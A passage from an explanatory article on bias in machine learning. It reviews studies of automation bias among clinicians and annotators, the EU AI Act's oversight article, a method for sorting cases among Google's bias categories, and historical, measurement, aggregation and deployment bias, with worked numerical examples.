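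*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 20 trainee radiologists. The ten junior trainees recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77% of cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was suitable and 45% when it was misleading. The ten senior trainees' rate barely changed, from 91% to 89%.

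These gaps combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of incorrect advice. If the junior trainees would have been right 60% of the time without advice, incorrect advice would account for only 15 points of their 32-point gap, and correct advice for the other 17. Testing a third group without advice would separate the two effects.

The tasks also differed, since Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists images, while Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave trainees written descriptions of invented cases. A senior trainee who reads that a lump has suspicious features can easily notice that a low risk estimate makes no sense. Finding those features in an image is harder, which may be why even very experienced radiologists in the earlier study often made mistakes.

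*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a language model. One group received error-free advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. Because these scores average all six cases, the flawed advice probably lowered scores by more than 12 percentage points on the three cases that contained it.

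| Study | People | What the figure compares or counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Right answers abandoned, out of those that met incorrect advice | 35% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Right estimates abandoned for incorrect advice, out of all assisted estimates | 7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Accuracy with correct and incorrect advice | 80% and 20% (least experienced), 82% and 46% (most experienced) |
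| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 trainee radiologists | Accuracy with suitable and misleading advice | 77% and 45% (junior), 91% and 89% (senior) |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Average score with error-free advice and with errors in half the cases | 85% and 73% |

Motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists' results are an exception.

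### When the task is too hard

Some errors that look like automation bias come from a lack of knowledge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. For each of ten tables, the workers judged whether a figure that supposedly came from an AI was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand so they could control the errors.

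The workers caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits and 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Someone who did not understand a rule would probably have made the same mistake without an AI's suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't treat the 69% of these errors that workers missed as a rate of automation bias.

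In a randomized comparison, some workers who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures, so they left more errors in place but also rejected fewer correct figures. The effect on overall accuracy was at most about two percentage points.

The workers' attitudes mattered more. Beck and colleagues had asked 1,230 of them about AI a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI, but also rejected more correct figures. The sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which gave them an advantage. They might do worse with a system that is right 95% of the time.

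When people build a dataset by correcting a model's labels, any mistakes they miss go into the next model's training data, so the errors in that data will tend to follow the first model's. Two annotators who accept the same wrong suggestion will also agree with each other, so high agreement between annotators doesn't prove that the labels are good. To check for automation bias, a builder can include some deliberately wrong suggestions and have other annotators label a random share of the examples without suggestions.

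### Distrust of algorithms

People can also rely on a system too little. Beck and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust automated decisions and prefer human ones. They cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than people.

People can make more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. In the study with CORA, physicians rejected correct advice that would have fixed their mistake in 61 cases, and gave up a right answer for incorrect advice in 17. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. When an AI contradicted their first identification, cadets showed automation bias 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups were equally reluctant to accept correct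 advice, and rejected it more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

People discount advice from other people too, so rejecting correct advice from an algorithm does not necessarily show an aversion to algorithms. According to research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. In one study of advice from an algorithm, participants moved about 45% of the way.

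An investigator can adapt the growling dog test to check whether automation itself matters. The investigator tells a random half of the participants that the advice comes from an AI system and the other half that it comes from a colleague. If both halves follow incorrect advice equally often, people are deferring to advice in general. This comparison fits Google's definitions best, since both definitions concern favouring an automated source over another source. Most of the experiments above don't include it.

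### Remedies

Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). It also gives an organisation the initial answers it needs to calculate adoption and resistance. But the physicians who used CORA and the pathology experts all answered first, and some were still misled. The rates at which they were misled may understate the problem in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

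Liu and Gao report that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the system's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A highlighted sum that anyone can check is therefore more useful than a long argument that sounds plausible. Citations should help for the same reason, but a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without proving the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that warn users when a search finds little and indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

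**Training and experience.** All the physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had been trained in AI literacy, and bad advice still lowered their scores. The trial can't show whether training helped, because it had no untrained group. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from older research that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that experts show it too. Knowledge of the task itself seems more useful. More experienced pathology experts gave the AI less weight, and the senior trainee radiologists were better at resisting misleading estimates. Experience was not randomly assigned, so other differences between these people may have contributed.

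If rejecting a suggestion means extra typing, some people will accept it to save effort. To avoid this, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether suggestions are correct and another group fix the rejected ones. Paying a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference in their experiment, perhaps because the bonus was only 75 pence.

A system can withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of hospital staff, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives (problems that people missed). One possible reason is that staff take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong. A team that uses this method should therefore count missed cases separately.

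More time may reduce the size of the errors. Among the pathology experts, harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the ten-second limit. The estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but this difference is uncertain because there were so few cases.

### Language models that rely on tools

Language models also receive advice from other software, and investigators can test them in much the same way. Liu and Gao asked models from four companies to check code for security flaws, and gave them notes, some of them false, from a program that analyses code. When a note wrongly indicated that the code contained a safety check, the models' detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False reports that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look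 for the check and find it.

Instructions in the prompt did not reliably make the models more careful. When the notes contained false assurances, one model's accuracy rose by 12 points after it verified each note in a separate step and was then shown which notes were false. The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been chance. A developer should test false assurances and false alarms separately, since an average of the two could hide the problem.

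### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially when it makes recommendations for human decisions.

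The Act originally scheduled these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who has to comply can check the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act.

Article 14 sets no maximum rate of automation bias and no test for it. The trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests that awareness alone gives little protection. An organisation that wants evidence of effective oversight could measure adoption and resistance among the people who will use the system.

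The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate. If two people each accepted wrong matches 35% of the time and judged independently, both would accept a wrong match about 12% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because both would be looking at the same two photographs.

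## How to decide which category a case belongs to

Many cases fit more than one of the five categories, and the choice matters because the label affects which fix a team tries. For example, a team that blames non-response for a skewed sample will send more reminders, which won't reach people who were never on the mailing list.

Before sorting a case, write down the target population, the sampling frame and what one example in the dataset stands for, such as a person, a crash or a photograph. Then answer these questions in order:

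1. Are examples or facts missing from the data more often for some kinds of case than for others, or did someone make a poor judgement? For a judgement, go to question 4.
2. Is a whole example missing, or only a fact about it? If only a fact is missing, the case is reporting bias.
3. Why is the example missing? It is coverage bias if the example was not in the sampling frame, sampling bias if the collector did not draw from the frame at random, and non-response bias if the person refused or never answered.
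4. What was the judgement about? It is group attribution bias if it concerned a group of people, automation bias if it concerned a machine's output, and implicit bias if it concerned the world in general.

A wrong label counts as a judgement, even though it is part of the data, because the example is present but an annotator described it wrongly.

The answer to question 2 depends on what counts as an example. In a collection of web pages, each example is a page, and the pages mention too few car crashes, which is reporting bias. In a register built from police files, each example is a crash, so a crash that nobody reported to the police is a missing example, which is selection bias under these questions. Google's definition of reporting bias refers to events, so it would cover both cases.

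### Book reviews and the cinema survey

Google's crash course illustrates reporting bias with book reviews, which people are more likely to write if they loved or hated the book. Google's glossary describes the same pattern in an optional cinema survey, where people with strong opinions are more likely to respond, but calls it non-response bias.

Both cases count as selection bias under the four questions, because a reader with a mild opinion who writes nothing is missing from the data altogether. Non-response is the closest of the three forms, but it fits the cinema better than the website, because someone at the cinema hands each person a survey, while the website only leaves a form open to anyone who wants to use it.

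Most researchers who study online reviews also treat this as selection bias. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, uses that term when the buyers who post reviews are not typical of all buyers. Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, use "reporting bias" for the silence of people with moderate opinions, but they count it as part of selection bias. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) calls it underreporting bias and adds acquisition bias, which pushes ratings up because people mostly buy what they expect to like. Acquisition bias would be coverage bias for a model that has to predict non-buyers' opinions of the product.

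Review sites can also have reporting bias in the narrower sense. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) points out that people choose what to mention as well as whether to write, and may describe only what left the strongest impression. For example, someone who reviews a novel and mentions only its shocking ending has taken part but left out most of the book.

Both labels apply only if the reviews differ from the texts the model will be used on. If the model will only sort new reviews on the same website, mild reviews will be as rare in use as they were in training, so the dataset matches its target population. The model may still misread mild reviews because it has seen so few of them, but that is a different problem.

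### Identical data from different causes

The inclusion rate explains why the dataset alone cannot settle such cases. A fact has to pass the same three steps as a person (being in the frame, being drawn and answering) and then a fourth, with a chance m(x) that someone who takes part mentions it:

r(x) = f(x) · d(x) · a(x) · m(x)

A low chance of answering therefore has the same effect on the data as a low chance of mentioning. Suppose again that 300 of a book's 1,000 readers feel strongly about it and 700 feel mildly, and compare two imaginary websites.

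| | Strong opinion | Mild opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 300 | 700 |
| Site A: readers who write a review | 30 (10%) | 14 (2%) |
| Site A: reviews that give an opinion | 30 (100%) | 14 (100%) |
| Site B: readers who write a review | 30 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Site B: reviews that give an opinion | 30 (100%) | 14 (20%) |

Mild readers of site A mostly stayed away, which is non-response bias. On site B they wrote as often as everyone else, but 56 of them only summarised the plot, and the builder discarded their reviews because there was no opinion to label. That is reporting bias. Both sites leave the builder with 30 strong reviews and 14 mild ones. Inviting more readers to write would help site A, while site B needs a form that asks every reviewer for an opinion. Sterner notes that different sources of bias can also produce identical distortions in ratings of sellers and products.

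To tell the two sites apart, an investigator needs records of how the reviews were collected, such as the number of invitations sent and the discarded reviews. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) gathered over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most platforms had mainly extreme ones. It also used experiments and surveys to confirm that people with extreme opinions were more likely to write reviews. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* used customers' private satisfaction ratings, an unusually good source because they existed whether or not the customer posted a review.

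### The front row and the head shake

Google's glossary uses the cinema survey to illustrate all three forms of selection bias. The builder wants to predict how much people enjoy a film and hands a survey to everyone in the front row at one showing. An investigator should answer question 3 separately for each group of missing people, because each group is missing for a different reason. People who never chose to see the film were outside the frame (coverage bias). People in the other rows were in the cinema, but the builder did not pick rows at random (sampling bias). Some people in the front row left the survey on their seats (non-response bias).

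Whether a case is coverage bias or sampling bias depends on the frame, the group from which the sample is drawn. In Google's example, a model builder surveys only the front row at a movie showing. Google treats everyone at the showing as the frame, so leaving out the other rows is sampling bias. If the builder had defined the frame as the front row, the same omission would be coverage bias, because the people behind would be outside the frame.

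The gesture-recognition model that treats a head shake as "no" could be a case of implicit bias or coverage bias. If the builder assumed that meaning and wrote it into the model or the labelling instructions, the bias is implicit. But the model could also learn it without anyone making that assumption, from correctly labelled videos that all came from places where a head shake means "no", which would be coverage bias. Both can occur together, since a builder who thinks the gesture means the same everywhere has no reason to film in other regions.

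Selection bias and out-group homogeneity bias can also lead to the same error, as two of Barriere's examples show. Barriere partly blames selection bias when a language model confuses Chilean with Argentinean Spanish, because the training data contain too little of either. Barriere's example of out-group homogeneity bias is a data scientist who puts Castilian Spanish in one category and every other variety in another. A model trained on those categories would also confuse Chilean with Argentinean Spanish, however much text it had. The list of labels is enough to tell which bias is present.

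Implicit bias and group attribution bias also overlap. Google classes the builder's distrust of toy poodles as implicit bias, but the builder also generalises from an individual to a group by concluding from one dog that the whole breed is aggressive. Question 4 separates the two by limiting group attribution bias to groups of people.

### A tie-breaker

If several labels still fit, the best choice is the label for the step whose change would remove the distortion. In the head-shake example, one could add correctly labelled videos from regions where the gesture means "yes", include each video's region as an input, and retrain the model. If the errors disappear, the cause was a gap in coverage. If they remain because a fixed rule still turns every head shake into "no", the cause was the builder's assumption.

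Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, studied 238,809 reviews from four online retailers, some written on the buyer's own initiative and others after an email request. The unprompted reviews averaged 3.88 stars and the prompted ones 4.3, mainly because far fewer of the prompted reviews gave one or two stars. This suggests that satisfied buyers often stay silent unless asked, which is non-response bias.

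However, the emails also led to a page that showed no other reviews, while people who wrote unprompted could see the existing ratings and might have followed them. Social influence may therefore explain part of the gap. The prompted reviews were shorter, averaging 160 characters compared with 300, so a remedy for non-response can bring in more people who each report less.

Marinescu and colleagues found another side effect in an experiment with 639 online workers. Some had to review their employer and others could decline, and some in each group received an incentive, such as extra pay or a reminder that their review would help others. Among those required to write a review, workers who got the reminder gave lower ratings than those who did not. Since nobody in that group could drop out, the reminder must have changed what people said. Using it to test for non-response could therefore change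 both who responds and what they say.

The tie-breaker can also give two answers or none. When a clerk accepts a wrong score from a model, either a better model or a more careful clerk would have prevented the mistake, so an investigator should record both faults. In the cinema survey, no single change removes the whole distortion. Changing a step would not remove historical bias either, because the data are already accurate. With old data, nobody can change a step to check the result, so the answer is an informed guess.

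### A résumé-screening system from start to finish

This invented case extends Google's résumé example. A software company trains a model on past applications to score new applicants from 0 to 100, and recruiters use the score to decide whom to interview. The target population is everyone who will apply next year. An investigator finds a fault at each of five steps.

| Step | Evidence | Label | Remedy |
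|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting applications | 40% of applicants come through agencies, but the dataset contains only applications from the company's website | Selection bias (coverage) | Add the agencies' files |
| Writing résumés | In a questionnaire, 49 of 50 experienced applicants and 46 of 50 beginners say they use version control, but only 10 and 30 of them mention it in their résumés | Reporting bias | Ask about each required skill on the application form |
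| Labelling résumés | Raters pass 60% of résumés that name their own academy and 45% of the same résumés when they name another; raters from neither school pass 52% and 51% | Group attribution bias (in-group) | Hide the school and label the résumés again |
| Choosing features | The builder deducts points for career gaps without having tested the idea; applicants with gaps pass the company's work test as often as others | Implicit bias | Remove the deduction |
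| Choosing interviewees | Recruiters abandon 27 of 60 right decisions when wrong advice comes from the model, and 9 of 60 when the same advice comes from a colleague | Automation bias | Have recruiters decide before they see the score |

Version control software tracks changes to code. Experienced developers take it for granted, so only 20% of those who use it mention it on their résumés, compared with 65% of the beginners who use it. A model that gives points for mentioning it will favour beginners. This is reporting bias rather than non-response bias, because all these applicants are in the dataset and only the skill is missing from their résumés.

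The raters from neither school help test whether the academy simply has a good reputation. If it does, they too should have passed more of the résumés that named it, but they passed only slightly more.

The category for the career-gap case is open to dispute. The builder and all the builder's friends have always worked without a break, and the builder assumes that a gap means someone is unreliable. This is implicit bias because the assumption comes from personal experience, but one could also call it group attribution bias because it generalises about people with career gaps. The choice makes no practical difference here because the remedy is the same.

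Labelling each fault is easier than determining which one kept a particular applicant from getting an interview. Suppose an experienced applicant deserves a score of 65 and needs 50. The applicant loses 9 points for not mentioning version control, 10 for attending another school and 12 for a career gap, which leaves 34. Correcting any one of these faults would leave the score below 50, but correcting any two would raise it above that. The tie-breaker therefore cannot be used to attribute the rejection to one bias.

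The order of repairs matters too. If the company adds the agencies' files before it hides school names, the raters will show the same favouritism when they label thousands of new résumés.

### Do people agree on the labels?

Two people can go through the same questions and still choose different labels. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from studies that used other lists of biases.

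In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight medical cases and pick out the cognitive biases in each from a list. Agreement about individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians came from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they probably knew more about such biases than most doctors.

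The physicians named an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied an incorrect diagnosis, and 1.75 when it implied a correct one. Knowing that something went wrong evidently makes people find more biases. Someone who labels faults in a machine-learning system should therefore study how the team collected the data and made its decisions before learning what harm resulted.

Clearer rules seem to help. For Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, two trained annotators searched 50 news articles for nine kinds of passage that exploit readers' cognitive biases, such as appeals to authority. Their average agreement was 0.53, using Cohen's kappa:

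κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of articles on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa can be low for rare categories even if people seldom disagree. One annotator found appeals to popularity in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50. But p_e was 0.87, because two people who each mark so few articles will agree on most of them anyway, so kappa was only 0.23. A team checking its own labels should report both numbers.

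Fettach and De Bie prepared their annotators in several ways that would also work for Google's list. They wrote down which pairs of categories people tend to confuse and how the two differ. They dropped categories that annotators could not identify reliably from the text. Confirmation bias was never a candidate because it depends on what a reader already believes. They told annotators to mark the shortest piece of text whose removal would eliminate the effect, which is similar to the tie-breaker above.

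Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, took a similar approach to biased computer programs. They removed types of bias that nobody could recognise without knowing how people would use the program, and set conditions for some of the others. Threshold bias, for example, requires a numerical cut-off in the code. After five rounds of practice and discussion, the two annotators agreed on about 98% of labels, but Basha and colleagues warn that this is not a formal measure of reliability because the annotators had talked through their disagreements.

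Neither project measured agreement without its rules, so we can't tell how much the rules helped. Medical researchers have made that comparison for a related task, in which raters judge the level of risk for each listed bias in a published study rather than choose a label. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* (Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues, 2023), six raters judged 20 studies of models that predict skin cancer. They then discussed their disagreements, wrote rules for this type of study and judged another 22. Agreement on the overall risk rose from 0.07 to 0.48, though some of the gain may come from practice or from differences between the two sets of studies.

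Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) report an even larger rise in agreement in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*. Agreement was −0.15 on five trials before the raters wrote instructions for their topic, and 0.42 on eleven other trials afterwards. With the instructions, agreement on the original five reached only 0.11, so the new trials may have been easier to judge. The raters spent about 40 hours practising and writing the instructions, after which the time needed per study fell from 169 minutes to 41.

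Missing people and missing facts are hard to tell apart in medicine as well. According to *RoB 2*, raters using an older version of the risk-of-bias tool had particular difficulty with incomplete outcome data, often the result of patients dropping out, and with selective reporting of results. The revised version did not solve the problem. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, found agreement between raters of 0.22 on missing outcome data and 0.30 on the selection of reported results, compared with 0.45 on whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random.

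Rules for classifying cases have limits. Kaiser and colleagues point out that raters who agree can all be wrong, and that another group might settle on a different standard. In their study, training barely changed agreement about data sources and the selection of participants, the part closest to selection bias. They say that raters generally disagree because they overlook information or interpret the same information differently. Training mainly helps with interpretation. Raters still have to guess if a paper does not explain how its participants entered the study, or if a dataset comes without a record of how it was collected.

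## Kinds of bias the five categories leave out

Historical, measurement, aggregation and deployment bias are four common faults that fit none of the five categories. They can occur even when a team has a complete record of how it collected its data, and having data on everyone in the target population would not remove any of them.

### Historical bias

Suppose banks refused for decades to lend to people in the south of a city. Families there could not buy homes, so they built up less wealth, and today 12% of southern borrowers default, compared with 6% in the north. A lender trains a model on correct repayment records that leave nobody out, and nobody who works on the model misjudges anything. The model predicts both default rates accurately and turns down southern applicants more often.

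Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, define historical bias as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should follow. Comparing the data with official figures can't settle whether a model has this bias, because the answer depends on a judgement about values. In their example, women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, in 2018, and someone had to decide whether image search results for "CEO" should match that figure. Google changed its results to show more women.

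The remedy can be the opposite of the one for selection bias. Suresh and Guttag suggest deliberately including too many or too few of some cases so that the data no longer mirror the world (*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, 2021 version). For the lender, this could mean approving more southerners than the default rates alone would justify, and someone would have to bear the cost.

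The boundary is less clear if the model learns from past loan decisions instead of repayments, because the labels then include the loan officers' prejudices. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning – What is it Good for?*, call this historical bias if the decisions were real, and annotator bias if people made them only to label the data.

### Measurement bias

Developers often have no record of what they want a model to predict, so they train it on a stand-in, or proxy. Measurement bias arises when the proxy matches the target poorly, or matches it better for some groups than for others.

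Suppose a court wants to predict who will commit another crime after release, and uses new arrests as the label. It releases 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 400 in each reoffend. The police catch half of the reoffenders in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and a quarter in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are therefore 20% and 10%, although the true rate is 40% in both. Collecting a better sample cannot correct this, because all 2,000 people are already in the dataset.

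COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, relies partly on such proxies. These include earlier arrests of the defendant and of friends and family, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019). Suresh and Guttag consider the proxies one reason COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. They point out that the evidence for this gap has a similar weakness, because it counts a new arrest as reoffending.

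A builder who believes arrests reflect crime equally well everywhere also shows implicit bias in Google's sense. But measurement bias doesn't require a false belief, since people often use a proxy they know is poor when they have nothing better. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) gives the example of students who could not take proper exams during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using historical school performance to predict their abilities treated them unfairly.

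Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary projects that show why the diagnosis matters. A heart-attack model misses more cases in women than in men, and improves when its builder adds more women's records. A hiring model rates women lower than men, but adding more women's records changes nothing because the model learned from human ratings that were unfair to women. To check for this, a builder can compare the proxy, here the human ratings, with a better measure for a small sample from each group. For the hiring model, that measure might be job performance after hiring, although rejected applicants would have no such record.

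### Aggregation bias

Aggregation bias arises when developers fit one model to groups in which the same measurement means different things. Suresh and Guttag's example is HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes whose results differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women.

In an invented example, patients in group A need treatment if their test result is above 6.0, and patients in group B need it if theirs is above 7.0. Results in both groups are spread evenly between 5.5 and 7.5. A model that uses a single cut-off of 6.5 wrongly leaves a quarter of group A untreated and treats a quarter of group B unnecessarily. If the groups are the same size, any other cut-off between 6.0 and 7.0 also gets 25% of all patients wrong and only moves errors from one group to the other.

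Sampling the groups in their true proportions doesn't help either. If group A makes up 90% of patients, the most accurate single cut-off is 6.0. The model then misclassifies half of group B, although its overall error rate is only 5%.

Separate cut-offs for each group would remove every error in this example, but to apply them the model needs the patient's group, or something else that separates the groups, as an input. People sometimes remove group membership from the inputs to make a model fairer, which would rule out the simplest fix here. Suresh and Guttag note that ignoring gender and ethnicity may make sense in hiring, where using them can be illegal, but not in medicine, where they can help explain a patient's symptoms.

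### Deployment bias

Deployment bias arises when people use a model for a problem other than the one it was built to solve. Some courts, for example, have used predictions of reoffending to help decide how long a sentence should be.

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of reoffending, and a model predicts this correctly. An extra year in prison would lower one defendant's risk to 30% and raise the other's to 50%, perhaps because that person would lose a job. The model gives both the same score, so the judge can't use it to determine which defendant a longer sentence would make less likely to reoffend. More data on who reoffends would improve the predictions but wouldn't show how a longer sentence would change each defendant's risk.

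Automation bias is one way deployment can go wrong, but a judge can misuse a score without deferring to it. The judge might weigh it carefully against everything else in the file and still use it to answer a question that nobody designed the model to answer. An investigator can check for deployment bias by comparing the model's documented purpose with a sample of the decisions people make with it.

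### Lists that include these faults

Suresh and Guttag's later version lists seven sources of harm. Besides the four above, it includes representation bias (too few examples of some part of the population), learning bias (training choices that widen gaps in performance) and evaluation bias (tests that do not represent the people a model will serve, or measures that hide its failures).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published another list in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022, Special Publication 1270). It has about 50 terms in three groups. Systemic bias comes from the rules and practices of institutions, statistical and computational bias from data and algorithms, and human bias from the way people think.

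Mehrabi and colleagues define 23 types of bias and place them on a loop between data, algorithms and users. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum and Batya Friedman proposed a much shorter list, based on whether a bias exists before a system, comes from its technical design, or emerges once people use it. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from two international standards bodies, separates human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions. Its human group includes automation, group attribution, implicit and confirmation bias, so it is the easiest of the three to combine with Google's list.

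| List | What it sorts by | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Guttag | Stage of the machine-learning process | Finding the step to repair |
| NIST | Institutions, data and algorithms, or people | Reviewing how an organisation chooses and oversees its systems |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Before, during or after design | Reviewing an old system whose users or surroundings have changed |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Links between data, algorithm and user | Studying systems whose outputs affect their next training data |
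| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Human thinking, data or engineering decisions | Agreeing on terms between a supplier and a buyer |

The court example shows why it can be useful to consider the loop. If the police respond to the model's predictions by moving patrols to the first neighbourhood, they might catch 60% of reoffenders there and 15% in the second. The recorded reoffending rates in the next dataset would then be 24% and 6%. The gap would have grown from twofold to fourfold, although people in both neighbourhoods still reoffend at the same rate. A builder who corrected the labels once would have to keep checking them.

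The next table maps Google's categories onto two of these lists. Suresh and Guttag classify cognitive bias among annotators as measurement bias, and the other matches follow from the definitions.

| Google's category | Suresh and Guttag | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | Measurement bias, if mentions serve as a proxy for facts | **Gap** |
| Selection bias | Representation bias | Representation, population and exclusion bias (statistical) |
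| Group attribution bias | Measurement bias, if it affects labels | **Gap** (ecological fallacy covers judging a person by their group) |
| Automation bias | Deployment bias | Automation complacency (human) |
| Implicit bias | Measurement bias, if it affects labels or features | Implicit and confirmation bias (human) |
| Experimenter's bias, under implicit bias | **Gap** | Data dredging (statistical) is closest |
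| **Gap** in the original five, later added | Historical bias | Historical bias (systemic) |
| **Gap** | Measurement bias | Measurement bias (statistical) |
| **Gap** | Aggregation bias | **Gap** (Simpson's paradox is closest) |
| **Gap** | Learning bias | **Gap** (amplification bias is closest) |
| Selection bias, for unrepresentative test data only | Evaluation bias | Evaluation bias (statistical) |
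| Automation bias, for undue deference only | Deployment bias | Deployment bias (human) |

Some of these matches are loose. Representation bias, for example, can occur without selection bias. If 5% of the adults in a target population are pregnant, pregnant adults will also make up 5% of a perfect sample, and a model trained on it may still have too few examples to work well for them.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. Mehrabi and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall but an equal or slightly higher rate within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Pooling data can cause aggregation bias even when no trend reverses.

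Matching the lists by name alone would produce mistakes. For example, NIST's glossary defines "human reporting bias" as relying on automation instead of looking for information oneself. "Aggregation bias" also has several meanings. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* uses it for false conclusions about individuals drawn from the whole population, which is closer to what NIST calls the ecological fallacy. Anyone who uses one of these terms in an audit should say which list it comes from.

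### Disagreement about what bias is

To study how AI researchers use the word "bias", Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues collected 6,520 papers that use it in the title, abstract or keywords (*Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, 2026). They used a program to sort the abstracts into 39 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. They kept the 24 topics that appeared consistently in repeated runs, then removed six that were incoherent or irrelevant.

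The remaining 18 topics range from medical applications to discrimination. Some papers treat bias as a social harm, while others treat it as a technical setting to adjust or even a useful preference. Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that standard lists of biases, such as Suresh and Guttag's, need to be expanded, partly because they neglect the forms bias takes in particular fields.

The variety comes partly from the search method. One of the 18 topics concerns the numerical parameters of neural networks, which include bias terms. Another includes work on bias fields, which are uneven brightness in MRI scans. These have little in common with unfair lending except the word "bias", so a list of faults in data and decisions doesn't need to cover them. The study is better evidence that researchers should define "bias" than that existing lists are missing 18 kinds of fault.

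*A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 415 papers and found that researchers often confuse two problems. In one, a model performs better for some groups than for others. In the other, its predictions depend on group membership.

Removing a difference in approval rates between groups can create a difference in how well a model performs for them. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so it performs equally well for both sexes, but it approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If the lender requires it to approve 50 of each, the model has to reject 10 men who would repay and approve 10 women who would not. The approval rates are now equal, but the model approves only 83% of the men who would repay and 100% of the women who would. A team therefore has to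 say which difference between groups it wants to remove, as well as name the source of the bias.

### One definition instead of many types

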